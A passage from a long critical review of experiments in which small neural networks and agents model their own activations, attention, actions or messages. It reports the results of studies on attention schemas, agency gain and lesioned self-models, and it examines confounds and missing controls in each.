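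A stop-gradient on the target alone would therefore make this activation grow, so the network would still be changing what it has to predict. Blocking the gradient through both the target and the prediction would stop the self-prediction loss from changing the hidden layer. The self-prediction outputs would then be ordinary probes, and the classifier would learn just as it does without them. This would be a useful test of how predictable the activations are, but it would remove the simplification that Premakumar and colleagues want to explain.

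### Are self-modelling networks easier for others to model?

Premakumar and colleagues suggest that as a network becomes easier for itself to predict, it should also become easier for others to predict. They compare such networks to dancers who can anticipate each other's moves, and speculate that self-models helped animals evolve complex cooperation. In their post, they propose that training AI systems to predict their own activations could make them easier for people to understand and for other systems to work with.

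None of their 2024 experiments tested this with a second network. The most direct test would be to train an outside network to predict the hidden activations of ordinary and self-modelling classifiers, separately, from the pictures alone. The researcher would again have to measure the error relative to the size of the activations, since smaller activations would lower the raw error even if the predictions were no better.

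Farrell, Ziman and Graziano (2024), in *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks*, tried a related test with networks that predict their own attention. In a transformer, attention is a set of scores that determine how strongly each part of an image influences the processing of the others. They trained networks to tell two kinds of picture apart, such as golf balls and garbage trucks. Some networks also had to predict their own attention, with 5% of the training weight on this task. They then retrained the final part of a second network to distinguish genuine attention scores recorded from the first network from scrambled ones, where guessing would be right half the time:

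| | Judging network predicts its own attention | Judging network does not |
|---|---|---|
| Judged network predicts its own attention | 80.9% correct | 70.6% correct |
| Judged network does not | 54.6% correct | 52.8% correct |

Self-prediction made a network's attention much easier for another network to judge. Giving the judging network self-prediction clearly helped only when the network being judged had it too. Farrell and colleagues also tested whether the added parts made networks better at learning new tasks in general. They retrained the networks on new pairs of picture categories and found no significant difference.

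However, besides the extra prediction task, the self-predicting networks had layers that set some of their attention scores to zero, and Farrell and colleagues recorded the scores after this step. Scrambling the scores scatters the zeros, so the judging network may only have had to detect whether the zeros formed a regular pattern. Testing networks with the same layers but no training in self-prediction would show how much of the advantage comes from the zeroing.

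In another experiment, pairs of networks coloured in a picture together. They earned points for each newly coloured pixel and lost points when both chose the same one, without seeing each other's current choice. Pairs in which both networks predicted their own attention earned 2.04 on average, mixed pairs 1.91, and pairs without self-prediction 1.76. In mixed pairs, the self-predicting network coloured few pixels while its partner coloured more and more. Farrell and colleagues infer that the partner had learned to predict the self-predicting network. But a network that colours few pixels is also easier to avoid, even if its partner can't predict which ones it will choose.

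Researchers who train language models to predict their own behaviour face the same ambiguity, and some have tried to correct for it. *Looking Inward* (2024) selects test answers so that they are as varied after training as before, to distinguish a model that has become better at predicting itself from one that has simply become more predictable. OpenAI's GPT-4o still showed an advantage after this adjustment. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compares the model's self-predictions with a forecast based on the average of other models. If that forecast also becomes more accurate after training, the model's behaviour has become more typical, which may explain some of its apparent gain in self-knowledge.

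## Agents given a model of their own attention

Graziano's interest in self-prediction comes from attention schema theory. To control an arm, the brain keeps a rough, constantly updated model of the body, known as the body schema. Graziano and Webb (2015) propose in *The attention schema theory* that the brain controls attention, the process by which some signals get more of its limited resources than others, in much the same way. It uses a simplified model of that process, called the attention schema. If the theory is right, people should lose control of their attention when the model fails. Supporters cite experiments in which something draws people's attention without their being aware of it. People then have less control over that attention, supposedly because their schema does not include it.

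That explanation assumes a link between the schema and awareness. According to the theory, people judge that they are aware of an apple because the brain has modelled its own attention to the apple. The model leaves out neurons and synapses, so people describe their awareness as something without physical parts. *Illusionism Big and Small* treats this as a kind of higher-order theory, since it applies one cognitive process to another. But *Towards full-stack functionalist theories of consciousness* (2026) points out that a model that helps control attention need not be the source of people's judgments about awareness. Experiments with artificial agents have tested only whether such a model helps them control attention and work together.

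An agent with an attention schema could do better than an agent without one for several reasons. It may receive information that the other agent lacks. The schema may also add units, weights or memory, and this extra capacity could help whatever it represented. Or the gain may depend specifically on modeling attention.

### Showing an agent its own spotlight

In *The attention schema theory in a neural network agent*, Wilterson and Graziano (2021) tested the control claim with a simple video game. A ball, one black pixel, falls down a 10-by-10 grid in ten time steps. At each step, each of the other pixels has a 50% chance of turning black, which makes the ball very hard to make out. Only a 3-by-3 window, the spotlight of attention, is free of this noise. The spotlight starts on the ball, and the agent can move it one pixel per step in any of eight directions. The agent also moves a three-pixel-wide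 paddle along the bottom row to catch the ball. The ball first falls diagonally, then turns straight down at an unpredictable point, so the agent has to keep following it.

The attention schema is a second 10-by-10 grid, where a black square marks the spotlight's position. The grid contains no information about the ball. The game draws the square, so the agent does not have to work out where its attention is. It still has to learn how its moves shift the spotlight and why keeping the spotlight on the ball helps.

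Wilterson and Graziano trained five agents from different random weights, each on 150,000 games. The agents had three layers of 200 units and a memory of everything that had appeared on the two grids since the game began. They gained half a point for each step with the ball in the spotlight, up to a maximum of 5 points, and lost half a point for each step without it. They also gained 2 points for catching the ball and lost 2 for missing it.

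With the schema, the agents kept the ball in the spotlight for about 8.5 of the 10 steps (a tracking score of about 3.5) and caught about 70% of the balls (a catching score of about 0.8). A paddle that never moved would catch 30%. Agents trained without the schema kept the ball in the spotlight for only about 5.4 steps (a tracking score of about 0.4) and were also poor at catching. When the researchers trained agents with the schema and then blanked the second grid, both scores fell sharply.

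The drop in scores when the schema was removed after training is weak evidence for the theory, because a network that has learned to rely on any input will probably do badly without it. The agents trained without a schema never learned to rely on one, so their poor scores are stronger evidence. Extra capacity does not explain the difference, because these agents had the same layers and still received the second grid, with all its pixels off.

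Extra inputs are harder to rule out. Wilterson and Graziano reply that the agents without a schema did have the necessary information, because the spotlight is the only patch of the first grid without noise. But that patch is not easy to find, because noise can look like it. At most one of the spotlight's nine pixels is black. Nine random pixels form one of 512 equally likely patterns, 10 of which have at most one black pixel, so a patch of pure noise has about a 2% chance of looking like the spotlight. There are 64 possible positions, and patches that overlap the spotlight are much more likely to resemble it, so a single picture will often contain more than one candidate.

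An agent could rule out some candidates by comparing successive pictures, since the spotlight moves only one pixel at a time, but these agents did not learn to do this well. Wilterson and Graziano accept that a larger network or longer training might have been enough for them to learn it. The schema therefore seems to have helped by giving the agent information in a usable form that it could otherwise extract only with difficulty, as the gap units did in the digit classifier.

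The game also shows the agent its paddle in the bottom row, without noise. Wilterson and Graziano compare this display to a simple body schema. Both displays show the agent the position of something it controls, and the experiment gives good evidence that seeing this position makes control easier. It is not evidence that the network monitors its own activity, because the spotlight's position is a setting in the game rather than an activation in the network.

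Wilterson and Graziano answer "yes and no" to whether the agent is conscious, because it has a simple version of some of the information that they think leads people to believe they are conscious. *Artificial Intelligence as an Opportunity for the Science of Consciousness* (2025) gives a more cautious interpretation, that the experiment supports the control claim but does not test anything subjective.

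### Does the schema have to be wired in?

In *Computational characterization of the role of an attention schema* (2024), Piefke, Doerig and colleagues gave an agent the chance to make its own schema. They kept the game but let the agent move the square on the second grid separately from the spotlight. The two started in the same place, and the agent then moved each one straight down, down and left, or down and right. It received no reward for keeping them together. The agent's network was larger than before, with 1,000 units per layer, but had no memory of earlier steps. The maximum tracking score in this version was 4.

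| Second grid | Tracking score | Catching score | Balls caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent moves the square | 3.74 | 1.73 | 93% |
| The square always follows the spotlight | 3.73 | 1.77 | 94% |
| The square moves at random after training | 0.93 | −0.03 | 49% |
| No square after training | −0.82 | −0.89 | 28% |
| No square during or after training | −0.39 | −0.84 | 29% |

The agent that controlled its own square did as well as one with a wired-in schema. The agent trained without a square caught about as many balls as it would have by leaving the paddle still.

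To find out what the agent had learned to track, Piefke and colleagues trained probe networks to work out the spotlight's position. A probe that received only the second grid was right in 61% of cases. The square and the spotlight start together and both drop one row at every step, so a probe was right in 40% of cases even when the square's sideways moves were random. This is a fairer baseline than the 1.6% expected from guessing among the 64 positions, and it implies that training added about 21 percentage points.

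A probe that received only the first grid was right in 60% of cases, and one that received both grids was right in 81%. So the square held information about the spotlight that was hard to get from the noisy picture. The square was often in a different column from the spotlight, so it was not an exact copy, and Piefke and colleagues conclude that hints about the position of attention are enough.

But the agent's square may have been tracking the ball rather than the spotlight. A trained agent keeps the spotlight on the ball almost all the time, so a square that followed the ball would also show roughly where the spotlight was. Piefke and colleagues report probes for the spotlight's position but not for the ball's. Shifting the spotlight off the ball mid-game could show which of them the square follows. The same kind of test could separate conflict from smudging in the digit classifier.

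Extra inputs are a less likely explanation here than in the original experiment. Apart from its starting position and its automatic drop by one row per step, the square contains only what the agent put there. Extra capacity is a more serious alternative, because the square was the agent's only way to carry information from one step to the next, so an agent trained without it had no memory. Wilterson and Graziano's agents had a memory and still did badly without a schema, although that memory held past pictures, not the moves they had chosen. Piefke and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with a memory or a larger network might need a schema less, and suggest testing this.

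They also trained one agent at each of five noise levels. They measured how useful the square was by how far the scores fell when the square moved at random. The fall was largest when each pixel had a 50% chance of turning black. With no noise, the agent can see the ball wherever its spotlight is, and when every pixel outside the spotlight is black, the spotlight itself is obvious. Training was also much faster at these extremes, taking 379 and 222 epochs, compared with 5,090 to 11,486 at the levels in between.

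This pattern only loosely fits the idea that a schema helps when an agent cannot easily tell where its attention is. The square added most to what a probe could learn from the picture when noise was 25%, but it mattered most for the agent's scores when noise was 50%. With only one agent per noise level, this difference could be due to chance.

The agent trained with 100% noise shows why decoding information is not enough to establish that an agent uses it. A probe could read the spotlight's position from this agent's square better than from one that moved at random, but moving the square at random hardly affected the agent's scores. In the terms used for the digit classifier, claim (b), that a probe could read the information, was true, but there was little sign of claim (c), that the agent used it.

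### Do schemas help agents work together?

Attention schema theory also predicts that a brain can use its model of attention to understand what others are attending to. *Attention Schema in Neural Agents* (Liu, Bolotta and colleagues, 2023) tests whether such a model benefits teams of agents. In the GhostRun game, each agent sees part of a field, and the team loses points for every ghost in any agent's view. In MazeCleaners, two agents share a reward for cleaning a 13-by-13 maze as quickly as possible.

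Liu and colleagues compared five designs. One had attention alone, and three added a recurrent module before, after or alongside attention. In the fifth, the attention schema, the recurrent module learned to predict the output of attention and switched individual attention scores on or off. This design did best in both games, including when the researchers tested GhostRun in an altered environment. But they call the advantages "marginal" and the results preliminary, and they present the rewards only in graphs, so it is hard to say how large the gains were.

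None of the designs received extra information about attention from the game. Three of the rivals also had a recurrent module, so extra capacity explains less of the results than it would if the only comparison were with the design that had attention alone. But the schema design still had additional layers for predicting and switching, so Liu and colleagues tried versions of it without the switching, or with the switching applied to the agent's actions or to the output of attention. The two best versions were the original and one that passed the module's prediction directly to the part of the network that chooses actions.

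All these versions learned to predict attention. Liu and colleagues did not test one that switched attention scores without learning this prediction, so the gain could come from an extra filter. They also left it to future work to test whether the module could predict another agent's attention. In GhostRun, an agent can improve the team's score by keeping ghosts out of its own view, without predicting what its teammates will do.

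Farrell and colleagues adapted this schema for networks that judged each other's attention and coloured pictures together. In the colouring task, pairs with two schemas earned 16% more reward than pairs with none. Their choices overlapped by 54.5 pixels on average, compared with 54.9 in pairs with one schema and 57.8 in pairs with none. Adding a schema to one network therefore reduced the overlap by about 5%, and adding one to its partner made hardly any further difference.

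Farrell and colleagues hypothesised that a network with a schema would be better at predicting others, but the results of the colouring task went against this. In mixed pairs, the network with the schema coloured few pixels, and they infer that this was because it was worse than its partner at predicting where the other would colour. The judging task gave the hypothesis more support, but mainly when the judged network also had a schema.

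Schemas also showed no sign of improving a network's control over its own attention. Networks with schemas classified pictures no better than ordinary networks. Farrell and colleagues had not predicted a difference in classification, but better control of attention should help if the task depends on attending to the right parts of a picture.

They use this null result, and a similar one for learning new picture categories, to argue that extra capacity does not explain the improvements elsewhere. If the additional layers only made a network more capable, it should have improved on these tasks too. But the estimated statistical power was only 6% in one comparison and 11% in the other, so the tests would usually miss differences as small as those observed. Extra layers might also help with patterns of attention scores but not with pictures. These experiments also lack the comparison that was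 missing from Liu and colleagues' work.

### A proposed test for larger systems

More recent work extends the idea to larger systems. *Attention Schema-based Attention Control (ASAC)* (2025) builds an attention schema into transformers as an engineering technique. *Frontiers of Self-Attention and Artificial Consciousness* (Normandale, Afsharnia and colleagues, 2026), a position paper with no new experiments, proposes that researchers look for models of attention in today's largest language models.

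Normandale and colleagues also describe the earlier work more favourably than the results justify. They write that attention schemas have "consistently" improved cooperation in artificial networks, and cite all four agent studies, but the agents built by Wilterson and Graziano and by Piefke and colleagues played alone. They also credit Premakumar's networks with an attention schema, although those networks predicted their hidden activations, not their attention.

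Normandale and colleagues' proposed test is more useful. A researcher would use interpretability tools, which analyse what happens inside a network, to find a variable that seems to model the system's attention. They would then change it and check whether both the system's priorities and its reports about itself shifted as expected. Normandale and colleagues call this a test for consciousness, but they do not claim that modelling one's own attention is sufficient for subjective experience.

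Such a shift would show that the reports depend on something inside the system, but not that the variable is a model of attention, because changing attention directly could also alter both the priorities and the reports. A stricter test would change the supposed model while holding attention fixed. If the system then reported attending to something it was not attending to, its reports would be based on the model rather than on its actual attention, much as people who have lost an arm can still feel it.

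## Looking for a self-representation in small recurrent networks

The game in Wilterson and Graziano's experiment showed the agent where its spotlight was. Evan Ye, an independent researcher, wanted to know what a network represents about itself without such help. In *From Prediction to Self* (2026), Ye describes a recurrent network that learns to predict a signal while its own actions disturb it. Ye reports that the network's predictions compensated for its actions, but that its state held almost no readable trace of having acted. Ye calls this the encoding gap.

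### A signal that the network disturbs

The network receives a signal with four channels, each a regular wave, and predicts the next values. Its core is a 192-unit gated recurrent unit (GRU), a common type of recurrent network that learns how much of its earlier state to keep at each step. The system also keeps running averages of the units' activity, some fast and some slow, and never resets them.

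A set of weights turns this state into a number, the action a, and the world adds 2a to the first channel. If that channel would have been 0.3 and the action is 0.5, the network observes 1.3. A gate switches the actions on for a while and then off. During the 50 steps after the gate closes, which Ye calls the trailing period, "I acted recently" is true but "I am acting" is not.

The network's actions depend on its state, and its state depends on observations that its earlier actions have altered. Ye compares this closed loop with a control network whose actions have the same statistics but are unrelated to its state.

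### The encoding gap

Ye trained a probe to recognise trailing moments from the network's state. Unlike with an ordinary probe, its errors also adjusted the network's recurrent weights, which pushed the network to keep the information the probe needed. The probe still recognised only 12.3% of trailing moments. Another probe, trained to tell whether the network was acting, was right 70% of the time over all periods. Ye attributes this mainly to active periods, when the action is visible in the current input.

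Claim (a), that the state contains the information, was trivially true for the near-tie in the digit classifier. But it needs evidence for a past action, because the network may have overwritten its earlier activity. Ye argues that the information was absent, not just hard to read, because several attempts to recover it failed. Ye lists these attempts among twelve falsified hypotheses.

| Change | Trailing moments recognised |
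|---|---|
| None | 12.3% |
| Actions 1.5 times as strong | 1.9 points more |
| Slow running average after the GRU | At most 34% |
| More powerful, nonlinear probe | 1.4% |
| Record of past action as an extra input | 56.5% |

The failures are weaker evidence than Ye suggests. A nonlinear probe should be able to do at least as well as a linear one, but this one did worse because it ended up giving the most common answer. That is a training failure, so it reveals little about the network's state. The running average reached 34% without any new input, which suggests that some information about past actions was recoverable.

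These percentages are also hard to interpret without the false-alarm rate. A probe that output "recently acted" at random 12.3% of the time would find 12.3% of the trailing moments. A probe that produced this output more often would find more of them without having more information.

### An input that records the action

The change that worked best was a fifth input, a running record of the size of the network's actions:

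τ(t) = 0.95 · τ(t−1) + 0.05 · |a(t)|

Ye compares this trace to proprioception, the sense of one's own posture and movement, and concludes that a network needs a dedicated channel to turn implicit knowledge of its actions into an explicit self-representation.

But the trace is a record of action. Suppose every action has a size of 1, and the trace is close to 1 when the gate closes. It then falls to 0.60 after 10 steps, 0.28 after 25 and 0.08 after 50. A simple rule could then identify the trailing period without a neural network, by checking that the trace has just shrunk by exactly 5% and is still at least 0.08. The rise to 56.5% therefore shows that the network kept some information from the new input. The right baseline is a probe that reads the trace directly. If that probe found more than 56.5% of the trailing moments, the network would have lost some of that information.

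Ye argues that too little training can't explain the original 12.3%, because the network with the trace had the same target and the same amount of training. However, the trace makes the task much easier. Without it, the network has to infer from the first channel whether its actions are taking effect, because the other four inputs do not include the gate's setting. It then has to remember this for up to 50 steps, which could easily take more training. Remembering also helps it little, because in most of these experiments actions take effect immediately, so they stop altering the signal as soon as the gate closes.

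Ye also used the trace to connect the network's state with the word "I". The system received sentences such as "i moved" during trailing periods and "the world changed" during quiet periods. A linear probe distinguished the two with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on each) of 80.1%, compared with 64.4% for the control. Ye presents this as a first demonstration that a readable self-state can anchor a symbol. But Ye decided which sentences went with which periods, and the probe made the connection. The result shows that the two kinds of period affected the network differently, but not that the network used "I" to refer to itself.

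### What can a network forget when its weights are frozen?

Ye's most ambitious claim is that a network keeps a self-representation only while it is causally useful for prediction. Ye tested retention in a task where actions take effect after a two-step delay. Ye first trained a closed-loop network and a control with an extra loss for signalling whether they were in an active period, then removed that loss. *From Prediction to Self* reports an accuracy of 94.9% for the closed-loop network and 53.9%, close to chance, for the control.

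Ye says that the control's encoding decays once the training signal is gone. But the weights are frozen during the test, so the network can't unlearn anything. Any decline must have another cause, perhaps that training had been correcting the answers as it went along.

A readout that ignores the network's state and adjusts only a bias can still score well while it is being trained, because each update moves the bias towards the current right answer. If the active and quiet periods are long enough, it answers correctly through most of each one. Once the updates stop, its answer never changes, and it is right about half the time. The control network could have failed in a similar way, which would mean that it never had a representation of its own activity. Its state, which the system never resets, might also have drifted to values that were rare in training.

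The frozen test can therefore show which network had the more readable signal when training ended, but not that the signal persisted because it was useful. One could test this by continuing to train both networks on prediction alone. If usefulness matters, the signal should persist in the closed-loop network and fade in the control.

Even a real difference between the two networks might have little to do with self-representation. The control's actions are unrelated to its state, so its state poorly predicts the disturbances they cause. The other network's actions follow from its state, which may simply make active periods easier to recognise. Researchers could test this by adding outside disturbances to the signal that the network can predict as well as those it causes. If the network also kept information about the outside disturbances, their source would not matter.

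Another failed hypothesis limits the claim further. Ye expected the network to keep registering that it had acted recently after the extra loss was removed, but balanced accuracy dropped from 80% to 70%. Information about current activity, by contrast, survived well in the retention test. Ye also tried to get the network to recognise when another agent had acted, but it detected fewer than 3% of the moments after such actions. It could separate the effects of its own actions from everything else, but could not tell which other agent had caused a change.

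### What agency gain measures

To measure how much a system benefits from knowing its own action, Ye proposes agency gain. Two readouts predict the next observation from the same network state, but only one of them also receives the action. Agency gain is the difference between their errors:

A = Err_world − Err_self

Err_self is the error of the readout that receives the action, and Err_world is the error of the other one.

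Suppose both readouts can predict the undisturbed signal perfectly, and the action is +1 or −1 at random, which raises or lowers the first channel by 2. The readout that is given the action makes no error. The other does best by predicting the undisturbed signal, which leaves a squared error of 4, so A is 4. If the action is always +1, the second readout learns to add 2, and A falls to 0 even though the network's actions alter the signal just as much.

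Ye mostly reports agency gain as a share of Err_world. This was 80.7% with regular waves and 99.5% with a chaotic signal. But it was also 98.8% before the network had learned to choose its actions, when they were still random. No readout can work out a random action from the network's state, so the readout without the action is at its greatest disadvantage. If the state fully determined the action, a good enough readout could calculate the action from it, and agency gain would disappear. The measure therefore depends on how much information the action adds to the state. Removing the trace of past action, which had made a large difference to the probe, left agency gain almost unchanged at 81.1%.

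Another preprint, *Agency emerges from asymmetric access to motor information*, defines agency in nearly the same way. Its Appendix A argues that, in the simplest case, the expected difference is zero if both predictors have the motor command or neither has it, and positive if only one has it and assumes the right delay. The preprint treats this asymmetry as the source of agency. The asymmetry also means that a researcher can guarantee a positive result by choosing which predictor gets the command.

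Ye acknowledges that access to the action can produce a large gap by itself, and uses a second test to show that the readout depends on the action. Replacing the action input with zero multiplied the readout's error by 17.3 once the network had learned to choose its actions, but hardly changed it in the random phase (a factor of 0.95). Ye explains that the actions in the random phase were already close to zero, so replacing them made little difference. The same test gave an average factor of 141.5 for networks that had settled on a nearly constant action. The test is clearly sensitive to the size of the actions, and a high score need not mean that the network has learned much about itself.

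The recurrent weights in these agency-gain experiments were random and untrained. Ye trained only the readouts and the weights used to choose actions, and acknowledges that the readouts found information the network already contained. Agency gain is therefore a fair measure of what an outside predictor can get from the network and its actions, but it is not evidence that the recurrent network developed a representation of itself.

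### One seed and no independent rerun

*When does a predictive system learn it's the one predicting?*, Ye's public request for an endorsement to post the paper, describes agency gain as "directly trainable". The tests in the later version go against this. When Ye trained the action weights to increase agency gain, the system's action became nearly constant, and the relative gain averaged −4.9%. It averaged 84.1% when the system instead compared four possible actions at each step and chose the one for which the two readouts differed most.

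That comparison used five random seeds, after Ye corrected errors in an earlier version. The other tables report only one seed, which is a problem for Ye's claim that a network should learn to perceive before it learns to act. With that order, the probe recognised 66.3% of trailing moments. When the network learned both together, the figure was 60.5% at a fast action-learning rate, 21.5% at a medium one and 40.3% at a slow one. This uneven pattern could easily be due to chance, and the gap between 66.3% and 60.5% is small.

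Ye has also softened some of the conclusions. The June preprint lists four "necessary" conditions for telling self from world, to be met in strict order, and the later version calls them sufficient. As of October 2026, no peer review of the study appears to have been published, and no one appears to have independently rerun the tests of the encoding gap or retention.

*From Detecting Agency to Doing Work* (Han, 2026) comes closest to a replication. Han started from Ye's released code and rebuilt the comparison of two predictors in a different small agent, with 40 seeds. Knowing the action helped again, as the mathematics would suggest. Han then asked whether detecting its own agency changes an agent's later behavior.

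Han's agent can choose an action that is attractive at first but harmful later. While the agent had a temporary memory of past episodes, every version avoided the harm. After Han cleared this memory, the version in which self-caused harm had also adjusted lasting parameters still avoided the harmful action every time, while the version without this slow learning never did. Agency gain was almost the same in both, at 0.828 and 0.825.

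The contrast is partly a result of the experiment's design. Han had switched off slow learning in the second version, so clearing its temporary memory left nothing to guide its choice. The experiment still shows that two agents can have the same agency gain and behave in opposite ways.

### Agents that check their own messages

Ye's network gained little from remembering a past action. In *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI*, Wu and Xiao (2026) designed a task in which an agent can benefit from noticing what has happened to its own message. Each of the two agents is a GRU with 128 units and has a private state of 0, 1 or 2. At each of ten steps, an agent chooses one action based on its own state and another based on its partner's. The right action is (state + context + time) mod 3, the remainder when the sum is divided by 3. The context is a number that the acting agent can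 see. For example, if the partner's state is 2, the context is 4 and the time step is 3, the sum is 9 and the right action is 0.

Each agent sees its own state only at the first step and never sees its partner's. It can send one of six symbols or stay silent, and sending one carries a small penalty. The symbols have no meaning until the agents develop a code. In a quarter of transmissions, noise replaces the message with a random one. An extra input, the echo, then shows the sender which message was actually sent.

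Wu and Xiao trained ten pairs of agents. Agents chose the right action for their partner's state 91% of the time with messages and 33% of the time without them. Senders were 11.8 percentage points more likely to speak at the next step after a corrupted echo than after a correct one. This increase appeared in all ten pairs, while receivers showed almost none. Pairs trained without an echo communicated nearly as well but did not respond to corruption.

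Wu and Xiao trained further pairs with different kinds of feedback to check whether the agents had simply learned to use an input that the researchers supplied. They altered either an agent's own symbol or its partner's in what the agent observed, and measured the change in the agent's probability of speaking next. These figures are not comparable with the 11.8 points, which come from a different test.

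| Feedback during training | Own symbol altered | Partner's symbol altered |
|---|---|---|
| Own latest message | +23.1 points | −0.1 |
| None | 0.0 | −0.3 |
| Own message from another episode | 0.0 | +0.1 |
| Both agents' latest messages, in random order | +23.5 | +7.0 |

The agents that received their own messages from other episodes had an input with the same mix of symbols but no information about the current exchange, and they learned to ignore it. Ye's retention test lacks this kind of control. The last condition is more surprising, since nothing in the input indicated which of the two messages was the agent's own. The agent may have remembered what it sent, but Wu and Xiao note that it could also have recognised its message by its style, since each agent develops its own habits in using the symbols.

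### Detecting a mismatch without responding

In all ten original pairs, a linear probe could detect from an agent's state, one step later, whether noise had altered its message. The probe was right 92.8% of the time on average, compared with 75% for always answering "no". The agents' behaviour varied widely, however. They spoke after more than 20% of corruptions in three pairs, between 9.4% and 9.7% in five, and less than 2% in two. So claim (b), that a probe can read the information, was true in every pair, while signs of claim (c), that the network uses it, were much stronger in some pairs than in others.

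An agent that detects an error and stays silent may still be making good use of what it detects, because speaking costs something and a correction is not always worth the price. Wu and Xiao estimated the value of a correction by letting the sender's next message through or replacing it with one from another episode:

| Step at which they forced a mismatch | Increase in speaking | Gain in partner's accuracy |
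|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36.0 points | 25.0 points |
| 2 | 16.2 points | 7.9 points |
| 3 | 2.6 points | 1.1 points |

By step 3, the partner usually already has information about the sender's state. When Wu and Xiao forced a mismatch at step 2, all ten pairs responded to some degree, and those that responded more gained more from it. Wu and Xiao now see the three groups as parts of a continuous range.

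### What does the agent compare the echo with?

Wu and Xiao conclude that the agent compares the echo with the message it meant to send. A probe recovered the intended message with 100% accuracy, but the message actually sent with only 74.7%. Wu and Xiao also changed either the transmission or only the echo of a correct transmission. Each change increased speaking by 14.1 points, so the agents were not comparing the echo with the message actually sent.

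The agent could still be comparing the echo with either the message it sent or its private state. The message normally follows from the state, and a probe could read the state perfectly at all ten steps. A comparison with the message would be about the agent's own earlier output, and would come much closer to claim (d), that the network represents a fact about itself. A comparison with the state would require only memory of a number the agent was given and knowledge of the code.

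A further experiment, with five pairs, does not distinguish between these explanations. Wu and Xiao changed an agent's private state after it had sent a message. This made the agent 52.3 percentage points more likely to speak, even when the echo was correct. When they also altered the message, the agent almost always sent the symbol for its new state and hardly ever repeated its old message or the altered one. They take this as evidence against a fixed reflex, which seems right, but an agent that checks whether the echo fits its current state would behave the same way.

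If an agent uses two of the six symbols for the same state, a researcher could separate the two readings by replacing one symbol with the other in the echo. The echo would then differ from the message but still fit the state, so an agent that responded would have to be comparing the echo with the message itself. A lack of response would be harder to interpret, because the agent would have nothing to correct.

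It is also unclear whether the agents have a distinct signal for "my message was altered". Wu and Xiao removed from the agent's state everything that one probe had used to identify the transmitted symbol. A new probe could still detect corruption at step 2 with a balanced accuracy of 89.2%. But another new probe could identify the symbol 43.2% of the time, about three times the chance rate. Once they had removed around 120 of the 128 dimensions, both kinds of information had nearly vanished. They therefore do not claim that the agents represent the error separately from the symbols involved.

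## Damaging the network to test its self-model

Wu and Xiao erased information from an agent's state to see what a probe could still read. A lesion is more drastic because the agent has to perform without the missing part. In *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?*, Phua (2025) removed a module called the self-model from small trained agents. The agents did their task as well as before, but their confidence was no longer related to whether they were right. Phua calls this a synthetic analogue of blindsight and considers it consistent with higher-order theories of consciousness.

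### An agent with a removable self-model

The agents move around a simple grid world and see a 7-by-7 patch of it. Each agent has these parts:

- The core is a GRU with 64 units.
- The workspace is a shared memory with four slots of 16 numbers each. Its name comes from global workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many processes at once.
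- The self-model receives 89 numbers: the 64 core activations, a 16-number summary of the workspace, scores for the seven possible actions, and two measures of uncertainty. It turns them into 64 numbers.
- The action policy chooses the agent's moves, and a separate output gives its confidence, between 0 and 1.

In the betting task, one of two cues appears briefly, partly hidden by noise. The agent then goes to one of two zones to indicate which cue it was. On half of the trials, the agent receives a signal to report its confidence. A value above 0.5 counts as a bet, which wins a point if the decision was right and loses a point if it was wrong. A lower value counts as declining the bet and scores nothing.

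The agents learned to act by imitating a program that always gave the right answer. Phua also trained the confidence output to predict whether the agent's own intended decision was correct. This output therefore works like the trained failure predictor for the digit classifier, but has a larger module between it and the activations.

Phua trained 20 agents from different random seeds and tested each one intact and with all the self-model's outputs set to zero:

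| | Intact | Self-model removed |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 88.5% | 88.2% |
| Type-2 AUROC | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| Confidence | Higher when the agent is more often right | Nearly constant, at about 0.54 |

### The wiring guarantees the collapse

The confidence output receives input only from the self-model, so setting the self-model's outputs to zero makes confidence the same on every trial. Every correct answer then ties with every error, so the type-2 AUROC must be exactly 0.5, as Phua found in all 20 agents.

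The wiring also protects accuracy, because the action policy in this experiment takes its input from the workspace and bypasses the self-model. The difference of 0.3 percentage points is presumably variation between test runs.

Phua explains that the policy reads the workspace "so that Self-Model lesions preserve first-order performance while abolishing metacognition". The experiment therefore confirms that the program is wired as intended. It can't show that a network needs a self-model to judge its own answers, because the confidence output had no other source of information. Phua's agents without a self-model also scored about 0.50, but only the self-model agents had been trained to predict their own correctness.

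Two control experiments have the same limitation. Phua replaced the self-model's outputs with random noise or shuffled them, and the type-2 AUROC again fell to about 0.50, because values unrelated to the current trial can't be used to judge whether the current decision is right.

Phua also calls the result a double dissociation, but showed only that damage to one part impairs confidence and not performance. A double dissociation usually also requires showing that damage to another part impairs performance but not confidence.

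The comparison with blindsight is also loose. The damaged agents' confidence stays at about 0.54, just above the betting threshold, so they bet almost every time they can. At 88.2% accuracy, they earn about 76 points per 100 bets. Intact agents declined only 4.4% of bets in a related test, so their better judgement could save them at most about 4 points per 100. Unlike the damaged agents, the blindsight patient GY kept some ability to judge his answers. *Towards full-stack functionalist theories of consciousness* reports an experiment in which his calibration score was 0.25 in his blind field and 0.45 in his normal one.

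### Confidence without a self-model

One could test whether the self-model is necessary by training an agent whose confidence output reads the workspace or the core directly. Phua did not train such an agent, but two of the results suggest it might do fairly well.

First, Phua compared the self-model with principal component analysis (PCA), a standard method that compresses data by keeping the directions in which the data vary most. PCA uses no information about correctness, yet its AUROC for predicting correctness was only about 5 points lower than the self-model's. The self-model had learned something useful, but a generic summary provided most of the same information.

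Second, in one of the agents, the intact self-model's confidence predicted correctness no better than chance, while a linear probe on the workspace did better. Phua says both that this workspace contained no information about correctness and that the self-model destroyed that information, which is hard to reconcile. The first claim rests on a measure that compares averages, so it may have missed information that the probe found. A single agent is weak evidence, but it shows that a self-model can lose information that a simpler readout would have kept.

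In *Natural statistics support a rational account of confidence biases*, Webb, Miyoshi and colleagues (2023) built networks without a separate self-model. Each network turns a picture into one set of activations that feeds two output layers. One classifies the picture, and the other learns to predict whether the classification is correct.

Confidence still did not always match performance. When Webb and colleagues raised both the contrast of the pictures and the noise, accuracy stayed the same but confidence rose, as it does in people. In another test, the networks had to distinguish two digits, one with fixed contrast and one with varying contrast. When they answered with the fixed-contrast digit, their type-2 sensitivity fell as their type-1 sensitivity rose. Webb and colleagues trace these effects to the mixture of contrasts in the training pictures. They report that the model also reproduces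 some features of blindsight after damage to the primary visual cortex. A blindsight-like pattern is therefore not good evidence that a system ever had a self-model or has lost one.

### Removing the workspace and adding noise

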